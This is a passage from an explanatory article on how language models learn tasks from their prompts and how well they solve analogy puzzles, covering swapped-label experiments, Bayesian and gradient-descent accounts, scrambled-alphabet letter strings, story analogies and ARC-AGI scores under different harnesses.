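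Jerry Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", whose meanings don't help with the task. Small models lost much of their accuracy, while large ones lost very little. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM stayed near chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters and rose well above it at 540 billion. The ability to learn arbitrary labels for this task thus appeared with scale, at least in the three sizes of PaLM they tested.

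Instruction tuning made PaLM better at learning "foo" and "bar", but the tuned models never fell below chance on swapped labels, while ordinary PaLM fell as low as 31%. Tuning does not always have this effect, since text-davinci-002 did fall below chance and belongs to OpenAI's instruction-tuned family. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes fine-tuning models on tasks whose labels are arbitrary symbols. This restored the ability to follow swapped labels, even though the training included no swapped labels. Small models without such training still failed in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), where their answers on film reviews matched the swapped labels about 52% of the time, roughly chance.

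### Does it count as learning?

In learning theory, a learner has learned a task if, with high probability, its error rate on new cases stays below a set bound. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) requires this to hold even when the new cases come from a different distribution than the examples. The definition doesn't require weights to change, so in-context learning can count as learning, but experiments are needed to determine how well it works in practice.

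De Wynter tested four models, including GPT-4o, on nine artificial tasks with up to 100 demonstrations. One task was to decide whether a string of binary digits contained an even number of zeros, and another was to check whether a series of moves led out of a maze. On most tasks, average accuracy was highest with 50 to 100 demonstrations. It reached 94% for finding a fixed pattern in a string, which is close to perfect because 5% of the labels were deliberately wrong, but only 61% for checking whether one string was another reversed. With enough demonstrations, the models did about as well when random words replaced the written instructions, so they must have been getting the task from the demonstrations.

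Accuracy fell as the test cases became less like the demonstrations, and it fell most when the prompt asked for intermediate steps. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning, but not a robust kind. The conventional methods in the comparison, such as decision trees, also got worse on shifted test cases in every task but one, so brittleness is no reason to deny that models learn in context. The study left out reasoning models, which de Wynter expects to do better.

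### Updating the odds on a task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, explain how predicting text could produce this behaviour. Documents tend to keep to one topic and format. A page of short biographies, for example, may give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, over and over. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is reading, which Xie and colleagues call the concept. A prompt saying that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, followed by "Marie Curie was", calls for the same inference, and GPT-3 rates "Polish" the likeliest continuation. For a finite set of concepts, the calculation is

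p(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

Each concept leads to its own prediction, and the model averages these predictions, giving more weight to concepts that fit the prompt better. Xie and colleagues proved that with enough demonstrations, the right concept gets all the weight if it is sufficiently distinct from the others, even though prompts don't look like ordinary documents. They also trained small networks on artificial documents built from hidden concepts. The networks learned in context, and the hidden concepts were crucial to this.

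An invented example shows how swapped labels could change a model's answer. Suppose there are only two possible tasks, labelling reviews normally or with the labels swapped, and the model initially assigns odds of 99 to 1 in favour of normal labelling. Suppose also that under either labelling, a demonstration has the expected label 90% of the time and the other label 10%. Each demonstration with a swapped label is then nine times as likely under swapped labelling as under normal labelling, so it divides the odds in favour of normal labelling by nine.

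| Swapped demonstrations | Odds of normal to swapped | Probability that the next label is swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 to 1 | 11% |
| 1 | 11 to 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 1.2 to 1 | 46% |
| 3 | 1 to 7 | 80% |

All three demonstrations are equally strong evidence, but a model that outputs the most likely label changes its answer only at the third. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) proposes that smooth average curves may hide sudden switches like this.

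Random labels do less damage because a normal label multiplies the odds by nine and a swapped one divides them by nine, so equal numbers leave the odds at 99 to 1. But at least ten of 16 random labels will be swapped about 23% of the time, which is enough to reverse the answer. A model that updated this quickly would lose far more than the 5 points in Min and colleagues' results, so their models must have given each demonstration much less weight. Similarly, a model that starts at 99 to 1 and keeps the normal labelling after 32 swapped demonstrations must treat each as less than 1.16 times likelier under the swapped labelling than under the normal one. Jerry Wei and colleagues note that larger models presumably start with stronger expectations. If so, larger models follow swapped labels because they give each demonstration more weight.

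The Bayesian account also fits de Wynter's result with random words, since a hundred demonstrations supply a hundred pieces of evidence and the instructions only one. Its main limitation is that the proof assumes the task in the prompt is already among the concepts the model has learned. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, use a different theory to reach a similar view, that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, found some support for this in a GPT-2 model trained on mathematical functions. When given examples of an unfamiliar type of function, the model tended to pick a function from the range it already knew.

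### Training data that favours context over memory

Whether a network can go beyond its stored tasks depends partly on its training data. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues trained small transformers on images of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained eight labelled images and then a ninth to label. A character's label never changed during training, so a network could store it in its weights. If the ninth character had already appeared in the sequence, the network could instead copy the label from there. To see which it did, they tested it on new characters with labels assigned at random in each sequence, so that only copying would work.

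Networks learned to use the context when the data was bursty, meaning that the same character came up several times in one sequence, and when there were many characters that each appeared rarely. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 strengthened the effect, as did giving a character different labels in different sequences. Ordinary text is similar, since an unusual surname may occur ten times in one article and then not again for thousands of pages. Looking back through the article therefore helps much more than memorizing the name.

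Networks usually relied on either context or memory, but they could use both when a few characters were very common and most were rare, in roughly the proportions of words in a language. However, Azizian and Hasan (2025) argue in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* that skewed distributions with many extreme cases help a model select the right task under unfamiliar conditions but make it generalize less well, especially from little data.

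In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) measured how many tasks a network must be trained on before it can solve new ones. In their experiments, a task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. Each demonstration gives a list of eight inputs, x, and a target, y, which is the sum of each number in w times the matching number in x, plus some noise. The network has to predict y for a new x after seeing up to 15 demonstrations. It is trained on only a fixed set of M tasks.

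One ideal strategy is to memorize all M tasks and average them, giving each a weight proportional to exp(−S/2σ²), where S is the sum of the task's squared errors on the demonstrations and σ² is the variance of the noise. This is the same calculation as in the example with reviews, with M possible tasks instead of two. The other strategy is ridge regression, which allows any w and estimates it as (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X contains the demonstrated inputs, y contains their targets, and I is the identity matrix.

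With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the memorizing strategy and did badly on new tasks. The effect of further training on the same tasks changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, bringing the network closer to memorizing below the threshold and closer to ridge regression above it. Above the threshold, the network therefore got better at tasks it had never seen, even though memorizing would have given a lower training loss. The threshold roughly doubled each time the length of w doubled, even though the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with that length.

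Chan and colleagues had stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks on the same kind of data for up to 50 million steps. In-context learning, measured as the ability to use new labels from the context, rose and then disappeared, while the training loss kept falling and the network relied more on memory. Using the context would have solved every training sequence, so the task did not require this change. Deeper networks lost the ability too. Training on more characters slowed the decline, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it.

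Something similar can happen in a language model after fine-tuning. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) gives an example in which a model was told that an invented person called Cxx1h lived in Kjheergg, then asked where Cxx1h lived. The base model repeated the city from the prompt, but a fine-tuned version answered "Kxxh", which it had presumably learned in fine-tuning. Ordinary pretraining is less likely to remove in-context learning altogether, because new documents keep introducing names and facts that no model could have memorized, whereas Singh and colleagues' networks saw the same characters with the same labels throughout.

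### A trade-off between fit and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain both the threshold and the fading with a single formula. They treat a network as a mixture of a memorizing predictor, which knows only the training tasks, and a generalizing predictor, which allows for every task of the same kind. Training shifts the odds between the two:

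log(odds of memorizing to generalizing) = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔK

N is the number of training steps. ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on the training tasks. ΔK is how much more complex that predictor is, since it has to store every training task. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate complexity by compressing the code and data each predictor needs, then raise each estimate to a fitted power β before subtracting. The constants γ and α, also fitted, control how fast evidence from training accumulates.

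Early in training, N is small and the complexity term dominates, so the network generalizes. As N grows, the better fit from memorizing can outweigh its complexity, and the network's ability to handle new tasks fades. More training tasks make memorizing more complex and reduce its advantage in fit, so the shift to memorizing comes later. If α were 0.5, doubling ΔK alone would make the shift come four times later.

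The formula closely matched real networks in linear regression, labelling items, and predicting the colours of balls drawn from urns. In linear regression, it explained an average of 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions, with only three fitted constants. It also correctly predicted that the time before fading would grow faster than the number of tasks.

Contrary to Raventós and colleagues, Wurgaft and colleagues found in urn experiments that even networks trained on very many tasks drifted slowly towards memorizing. The threshold may therefore depend partly on when training stops. Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the label "non-Bayesian", because a Bayesian who thought every w possible would use exactly ridge regression. Whether a network counts as Bayesian depends on which tasks its assumed prior includes.

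A language model may have many more than two strategies, and nobody has a list of its training tasks from which to calculate ΔL and ΔK. The formula is therefore strong evidence about small networks but only a plausible guide to large ones. It does show that a single network can both recall known tasks and learn new ones, in proportions that change during training.

### Gradient descent without changing the weights

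A rival account says that a transformer trains a small temporary model on the demonstrations as it reads them. Training normally works by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For a linear model that predicts y as Wx, with W starting at 0, one step on N demonstrations gives a new input x the prediction

(η/N) × sum over demonstrations of yᵢ(xᵢ · x)

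where η is the learning rate, or step size. An attention head can do the same calculation. It compares the new input with each demonstrated input, which gives xᵢ · x, and uses the result to weight the demonstrated answer yᵢ. Suppose the demonstrations say that 1 goes with 2 and 2 goes with 4, the new input is 3 and η is 0.4. Gradient descent moves W from 0 to 2 and predicts 6. Attention computes 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6), which is also 6, without changing any of the network's weights.

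von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved that one layer of simplified attention can carry out such a step exactly. They then trained a layer of this kind on random regression problems, and its weights came to match their construction. Networks with more layers did better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to correct for the shape of the error surface. Akyürek and colleagues independently found a more elaborate construction. Like Garg and colleagues before them, they showed that trained transformers could match the accuracy of models fitted by gradient descent.

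All three groups trained their networks directly on an endless supply of regression problems. It is not very surprising that such a network finds a good method for regression, and this does not show that predicting web text produces the same method. Von Oswald and colleagues also left out the softmax step of ordinary attention, and they expect their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. Even for a simplified one-layer network, *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that training leads to a step of gradient descent under a certain condition on the data, but not in general.

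The gradient-descent and Bayesian accounts can also be compatible. The Bayesian account specifies which answer a model should give, and gradient descent is one way to compute it. On linear regression, gradient descent that stops early gives much the same predictions as ridge regression, so we may not be able to tell from a network's answers alone which procedure produced them.

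## Tests of analogical reasoning

Reasoning by analogy means applying a relation from a familiar case to a new one. The standard psychological account is Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory of 1983. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (Donvito and Lieto, 2026) illustrates the theory with an electric circuit. Electrons move through a circuit much as passengers move through subway tunnels, and a resistor reduces the current much as a narrow barrier at the entrance reduces the flow of passengers. Electrons and passengers have almost nothing in common, but the relations between the parts match in both cases.

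Donvito and Lieto draw four principles from the theory. Each element of one case corresponds to at most one element of the other. If two relations correspond, the things they relate must correspond too, so matching "the barrier slows the passengers" with "the resistor slows the electrons" requires pairing the barrier with the resistor. People prefer mappings that preserve a system of connected relations over mappings that preserve isolated ones. Finally, an analogy must support new conclusions about the less familiar case, such as the guess that a second resistor would reduce the current further.

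Analogy puzzles are a demanding test of whether a model can infer a rule from its prompt, because the prompt usually gives only one example.

### Solving a letter-string puzzle

Douglas Hofstadter proposed letter strings in 1985 as a miniature world for studying analogy. In the puzzle "abcd becomes abce; what does ijkl become?", the solver first compares abcd with abce and sees that only the last letter has changed, from d to e. The solver can describe this change as "the last letter becomes e" or as "the last letter becomes the next one in the alphabet". The solver then matches abcd with ijkl letter by letter, so that d corresponds to l, and applies the rule to l. The first description gives ijke and the second gives ijkm.

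Both answers follow from a rule that fits the example, so the puzzle has no single correct answer. Most people say ijkm, but researchers score that as correct because it uses the more abstract relation. Other puzzles require the solver to reinterpret the new string before applying the rule. To change iijjkkll, the solver must treat each pair of letters as a unit, which gives iijjkkmm. The rule can also apply to words, as when "cold cool warm" becomes "cold cool hot".

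### GPT-3 against college students

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave puzzles like these to GPT-3 and to students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The model was text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned with human feedback. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2023.

They also invented a test called the Digit Matrices. It is based on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known intelligence test in which people complete a three-by-three grid of shapes, but it uses digits instead of shapes. In an easy problem, the rows are "2 3 4", "3 4 5" and "4 5 ?", and the answer is 6. Harder problems combine up to three rules or require logical operations on sets of digits.

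The table shows GPT-3's odds of a correct answer divided by the students' odds. If students got half the problems right, a ratio of 1.88 would mean that GPT-3 got about 65% right.

| Test | Students | Odds ratio, GPT-3 to students |
|---|---|---|
| Digit Matrices, writing the answer | 40 | 1.88 |
| Digit Matrices, choosing from a list | 40 | 6.27 |
| Letter strings | 57 | 1.76 |
| Analogies between stories | 54 | 0.37 |

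GPT-3 also matched or beat people on three of four sets of verbal analogies, of the form "A is to B as C is to what?", and did slightly worse on the fourth. Individual scores varied widely, and the best student solved every matrix problem. GPT-3 and the students tended to do worse on the same types of problem, with a correlation of 0.7 across types of letter string and 0.39 across types of matrix.

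Stories were GPT-3's clearest weakness. Each problem gave a source story and two candidates, only one of which had the same pattern of cause and effect as the source. GPT-3 did better than chance when the candidates' characters and settings were like the source's. When they were not, its advantage over chance was not statistically significant, whereas 15 of the 54 students chose correctly every time.

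GPT-3 could use an analogy to solve a problem, but not reliably. It did not give the intended answer when asked how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming healthy tissue. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, and GPT-3 gave it after reading a story about a general who splits up his army so that small groups converge on a fortress. Another problem, which psychologists had given to children, was to move gumballs to a distant bowl using a cane, a tube and other objects. GPT-3 correctly matched the parts of this problem with those of a story about a genie moving jewels, but its plans made no mechanical sense. Webb and colleagues attributed this failure to its physical reasoning, not its analogical reasoning.

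"Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models" concluded that GPT-3 had acquired an emergent, "zero-shot" ability to reason by analogy. Zero-shot here means that the model had no direct training on the task. In work on prompting, the term more commonly means that the prompt contains no examples. By that definition, letter-string puzzles are closer to one-shot, because the first pair of strings serves as a demonstration.

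### Scrambled alphabets

GPT-3's training data included a great deal of text about the ordinary alphabet, and possibly about letter-string puzzles too. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues had proposed a way to check whether a model depends on such familiar material. They created counterfactual tasks by changing a basic convention of a familiar task, for instance by asking for sums in base 9. A model that uses a general procedure should do about as well as before, while one that relies on patterns specific to the usual version should do worse. GPT-4 and three other models beat chance on most of the counterfactual tasks but did worse than on the familiar versions, which suggests that they relied partly on general procedures and partly on patterns specific to the usual versions.

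Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, a commentary first posted in 2023, applied the idea to letter strings. They put a scrambled alphabet, "xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse", in the prompt and widened the interval between letters from one place to two. If "xylk" becomes "xylb", k has moved two places, past w to b. The same change turns "tnjr" into "tnja". The 121 University of Washington students they tested did about as well on these puzzles as on ordinary ones. GPT-3 got fewer than 10% right on four of the six types. On the other two, removing a repeated letter and sorting a string, it did about as well as on ordinary puzzles, perhaps because those answers only require letters already in the string.

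Hodel and West inferred that GPT-3's earlier success came from its training data. They also objected to the term "zero-shot", since websites discuss letter-string puzzles and nobody had shown that GPT-3's training data excluded those discussions. The objection is fair for letter strings but much weaker for the Digit Matrices, which did not exist before the study. Hodel and West admit that their own standard, that no variation of a problem may occur in the training data, is nearly impossible to verify.

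Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell ran a more systematic version in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024). They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, and also made up alphabets of non-letter symbols. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 136 people recruited online, and excluded two of the people for failing attention checks. Across all alphabets, people solved 75% of the puzzles, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People's accuracy stayed fairly constant from one alphabet to another, but the models' accuracy fell when letters moved and fell sharply again when symbols replaced them.

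A model might fail because it misunderstood the made-up alphabet, so Lewis and Mitchell asked the models which letter came just after or before a given one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for pairs with at least one moved letter, and for symbols.

| Model and question | 2 letters moved | 5 moved | 10 moved | 20 moved | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, next letter | 82 | 76 | 85 | 84 | 100 |
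| GPT-3.5, next letter | 89 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 94 |
| GPT-4, next letter | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-3.5, previous letter | 49 | 72 | 92 | 87 | 94 |
| GPT-4, previous letter | 93 | 97 | 100 | 98 | 100 |

GPT-4 almost always found the neighbouring letter or symbol, yet failed most of the puzzles. The puzzles require more than naming the next letter, which only involves finding a letter in the list and copying what follows it. A model must also detect, without instruction, that two letters in the example are neighbours, and then apply this relation elsewhere.

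### Is a counting failure a failure of analogy?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, attributed language models' errors on scrambled-alphabet problems to poor counting rather than poor analogical reasoning. They argued that a scrambled alphabet forces the solver to find each letter's position by counting along the list. GPT-4 correctly stated the interval between two letters of the scrambled alphabet only 10.8% of the time, even though the intervals never exceeded two places.

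They therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer code. It usually wrote a short program to look up the letters' positions, without being told to. For the change from "qahv" to "qahm", the program returned 12, 13, 14, 15 and 12, 13, 14, 17. GPT-4 concluded that the last letter moves two places and correctly turned "kwbf" into "kwbt". With code, its accuracy rose from 21.7% to about that of the roughly 200 people in the study. Asking GPT-4 to write out its reasoning first also helped, but less than code did.

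The code-running version also differed in its settings and prompt, so Webb and colleagues tested it with instructions not to run code. Its accuracy fell to 22.5%, which is good evidence that the code made the difference. They also tried a second scrambled alphabet, in case GPT-4 had seen Hodel and West's published puzzles in training, and got nearly the same results.

GPT-4 with code still got 20 of 60 puzzles wrong at the narrow interval and 30 of 60 at the wide one, according to the error counts in Webb, Holyoak and Lu's 2024 preprint of the reply. At the wide interval, it failed nine of ten puzzles that required extending a sequence, because it assumed that the gap was one place instead of using code to measure it. These failures support the counting explanation. But GPT-4 also failed every puzzle that required repairing a sequence with one wrong letter, at both intervals. In 16 of those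 20 failures, its answer followed a different rule that also fitted the example, so exact scoring understates its analogical ability.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, rejected the counting explanation. They argued that solving these puzzles requires knowing only what it means for one letter to follow another in the given alphabet, not that b is the sixth letter and p the twenty-first. They added that Hofstadter had designed letter strings to keep arithmetic out. Turning letters into numbers replaces an unfamiliar puzzle with a familiar one, such as "5 6 7 8 becomes 5 6 7 9". Webb and colleagues accepted this description but saw nothing wrong with the conversion. They argued that people also solve new problems by recasting them as familiar ones, and that GPT-4 did so without being told to.

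Psychologists had a similar disagreement long before language models. In Gentner's approach, a solver first represents each case and then maps one onto the other, so a model can fail at representation and still be good at mapping. Hofstadter, who had built computer models of analogy with Mitchell, holds that seeing a situation in the right terms cannot be separated from making the analogy. On his view, a model that cannot work out that b is two places after k has failed at part of the analogy.

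Gentner's separation is more useful for diagnosis. A solver that miscounts may still understand the analogy, just as a student who gets a physics problem wrong through bad arithmetic may still understand the physics. The code experiment shows that the same GPT-4 could find and apply a relation in an alphabet it was unlikely to have seen, once code supplied the positions of the letters. Its low scores on scrambled alphabets therefore do not prove that its other successes were only retrieval, though they do show that it could not reliably solve simple analogies without a code tool. The counting explanation is more convincing for the wide interval, where the solver has to measure a gap, than for the narrow one, where it only has to recognise a neighbouring letter.

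Counting cannot explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. They moved the blank in the Digit Matrices from the bottom right corner to a random cell. In a separate test, they replaced the digits with symbols.

| Percentage correct | Original matrices | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 48.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 47.7 | 79.2 |

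Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference, which counts against the idea that the models had memorised digit patterns. (The symbol version left out rules that depend on numerical order.) Moving the blank lowered GPT-4's score by 33 points, although the model correctly located the blank in all nine positions of a simple matrix. A model can fill a blank at the end by continuing the text, which is what pretraining prepares it to do. To fill one in the middle, it has to use later cells and answer out of sequence. GPT-4 had evidently found rules in the matrices, but could use them reliably only when the blank was at the end.

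People's accuracy also fell, from 75% to 36%, when puzzles added one complication, such as grouped letters or a longer target. Claims that a model reasons at a human level therefore depend heavily on which puzzles researchers choose and whom they recruit.

### Later models on the same alphabet

In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (November 2026), Long, Xu and Parhi gave five newer models Webb and colleagues' puzzles in one scrambled alphabet. They tested each model configuration on 1,200 problems, 100 for each of the six types at each interval. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ran at high reasoning effort and the others at their default settings.

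| Model | Correct at interval 1 (%) | Correct at interval 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.17 | 97.33 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50 | 85.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67 | 76.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33 | 62.67 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67 | 29.50 |

People in Webb and colleagues' earlier study scored 51.5% at the wider interval. Four of the five models beat that figure, and GPT-5.4 nearly doubled it. The comparison is loose because Long and colleagues tested no people, and other groups of people have done better on similar puzzles.

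GPT-5.4's scores are strong evidence that language models can handle scrambled alphabets. Even at low effort, it scored 89.33% at the narrow interval. Long and colleagues do not mention giving the models a code tool, so written reasoning was apparently enough for GPT-5.4 to keep track of positions. GLM-5.3 took the longest, at about 64 seconds per problem, but had the lowest score.

The weaker models still had the familiar difficulties. GLM-5.3's accuracy halved when the interval widened, which is consistent with trouble measuring gaps. At the wide interval, Qwen3.8-27B solved only 3% of the puzzles that required repairing a sequence, and GLM-5.3 only 7%. GPT-4, using code, had failed the same puzzles, often by following another valid rule. Long and colleagues accepted only exact matches to the intended answer, so some of the weaker models' failures may also have been reasonable answers.

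Webb and colleagues had posted their puzzles online by 2024, so models trained since then could have learned from them or from the papers that explain them. This alphabet may therefore no longer be counterfactual in the original sense. A fresh alphabet for each model would be a better test and would be easy to make. Letter strings are also useful for studying what happens inside a model. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses them to look for part of the mechanism, including symbol abstraction heads, which are attention heads thought to turn particular tokens into abstract variables.

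### Analogies between stories

Stories have many more meaningful details than letter strings or digits, so shared words or settings can mislead a model. In one of the problems Webb and colleagues used, a hungry mule sees some pears, suspects they are rotten, and wants to check but cannot reach them. The correct match is a girl who suspects some records are bad and wants to buy them to find out but cannot afford them. In the wrong match, the events are much the same but the causes differ, because the girl decides that the records are probably boring only after learning that she cannot afford them.

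GPT-4 did better than GPT-3 on these stories, but not entirely for the right reasons. When Lewis and Mitchell repeated the test, it got all 18 problems right with the correct story first and 13 of 18 with it second. People scored 78% in both orders. The correct stories also tended to follow the source almost sentence by sentence, so Lewis and Mitchell rewrote them to remove this clue. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72% and people's from 78% to 70%. With only 18 stories, the difference between those two declines could be chance, though the effect of order is harder to dismiss. (Order and wording affect many other tasks as well.)

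A wrong answer can also come from a model that has the relevant information internally but does not use it. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with probes, small classifiers trained to extract information from a model's activations. One task was to rank stories by how well they illustrated the same proverb as a given story. The other was to find phrases with parallel structure in Augustine's Latin sermons. The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the true matches rank near the top.

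| Method | Stories | Latin phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on Llama 3 models | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Prompting Llama 3 models | 0.35 | 0.17–0.18 |
| Prompting GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Prompting Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Distance between phrases alone | not tested | 0.98 |

On the Latin task, the probes scored 0.93 and the prompted models 0.17, but the two tests offered different clues. Parallel phrases usually stand close together, and a ranking based only on distance scored 0.98, so the probes may have detected mostly position in the text. When McGovern and colleagues prompted the models, they shuffled the candidates to remove this clue. The gap between the scores is therefore weak evidence that the models encode far more than they can express.

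For stories, where distance did not help, probing revealed no hidden ability. The small Llama models scored about 0.35 whether probed or prompted, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.82 when prompted. The study is therefore stronger evidence that larger commercial models had become much better at story analogies than that smaller models had a hidden ability to understand them. Outside researchers cannot run the same probes on the two commercial models because their activations are not public.

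### Grid puzzles and games

The best-known test of visual analogy is ARC-AGI, which the researcher François Chollet devised. In its first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, but all the rules draw on concepts that people find easy. Language models can take the grids as numbers that stand for colours, so a high score does not require the ability to process images.

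In the ARC Prize competition, programs have to solve hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Yi-Chia Chen's winning system earned the first Grand Prize, as *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) also reports.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player gets a 64-by-64 grid and a set of permitted actions, but no rules and no stated goal. The games test exploration and planning as well as analogy, which a player uses to apply what it learned on one level to the next. People can finish all the games. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline. A score of 100% means the model completed every level at least as efficiently as that baseline.

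A model needs software, called a harness, to pass it the grids, carry out its actions and keep its notes. ARC Prize runs models on a standard harness, and sometimes also on one adapted to a particular developer's models. Results on the semi-private games, which are not public, differ greatly between the two harnesses.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness (%) | Adapted harness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
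| March | Best model at launch | 0.51 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | about 70 | 100 |

The March and July figures come from Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, and the September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%. Faisal puts its score without the adapted harness about 30 points lower.

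On the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories to fit in the context window. Neither change gives the model any information about the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the effect of the two changes on GPT-5.6 Sol.

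Most of the progress since July came from the model, since the rise from 7.78% to GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% took place on the standard harness. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is right that the adapted harness accounts for the last 37 points. Reasoning effort also mattered on the standard harness, where ARC Prize measured 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at the maximum. On the adapted harness, every setting from medium up scored at least 98%, presumably because a model that keeps its earlier reasoning has less to work out again.

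Which score to use depends on the question, as it did with GPT-4 and its code. The standard harness compares models from different companies more fairly, but it discards the model's reasoning between moves, a handicap no human player has. The adapted harness therefore better measures what a user could get from the model. With the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed that the model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them, which looks much more like working out a rule than recalling an answer.

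Other harnesses supply a method as well as memory. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. They reported a score of 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, without changing any weights. The researchers contributed to that result by choosing the method and by running a stronger model on games where the first had scored below 80%. The figure is also not comparable with those in the table because anyone can play and study the public games.

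### Without task-specific training?

Webb and colleagues found GPT-3's results remarkable because nobody had trained it to solve analogies. That is harder to say of the systems that now score highest. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry, built on the open language model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. Its weights do not change during a game, so it learns only through its context and files where it records confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts. In that sense it is a striking case of in-context learning. But one submission for each contest used weights that Frieder had further trained by reinforcement learning on records of the system's own attempts.

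No weights were trained on the test games, but the system was already familiar with this kind of task. Such training can teach a model how to approach an ARC game, when to test a guess and how to keep notes, but the model must still discover the rules of each new game. A high score therefore shows that the model can generalise to new rules within a family of tasks, but not that this ability arose without training for that family.

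Task-specific training can work fairly well even without a language model. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Mithil Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch for an hour and a half on only ARC puzzles, including the worked examples from the test puzzles. It solved 44% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, more than many language models, but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Moderate scores on ARC-AGI-1 are therefore weak evidence of general ability. The high scores on ARC-AGI-2 evidently require more than a few examples of the format.

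Reasoning models such as GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra probably had more preparation for analogy puzzles than GPT-3 but less than a system built for ARC. Their developers reward them for solving large numbers of problems, and puzzles with a hidden rule and a checkable answer are easy to generate in bulk. If the training included such puzzles, success at analogy would not be emergent on the stricter reading of Bommasani's definition. If it included only mathematics and programming, the transfer to grids and scrambled alphabets would be impressive, but "without task-specific training" would still understate the models' preparation. GPT-3's results on the newly invented Digit Matrices therefore remain better evidence that analogical reasoning can emerge without training on such puzzles than GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

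## The circuits behind in-context learning and rule-finding

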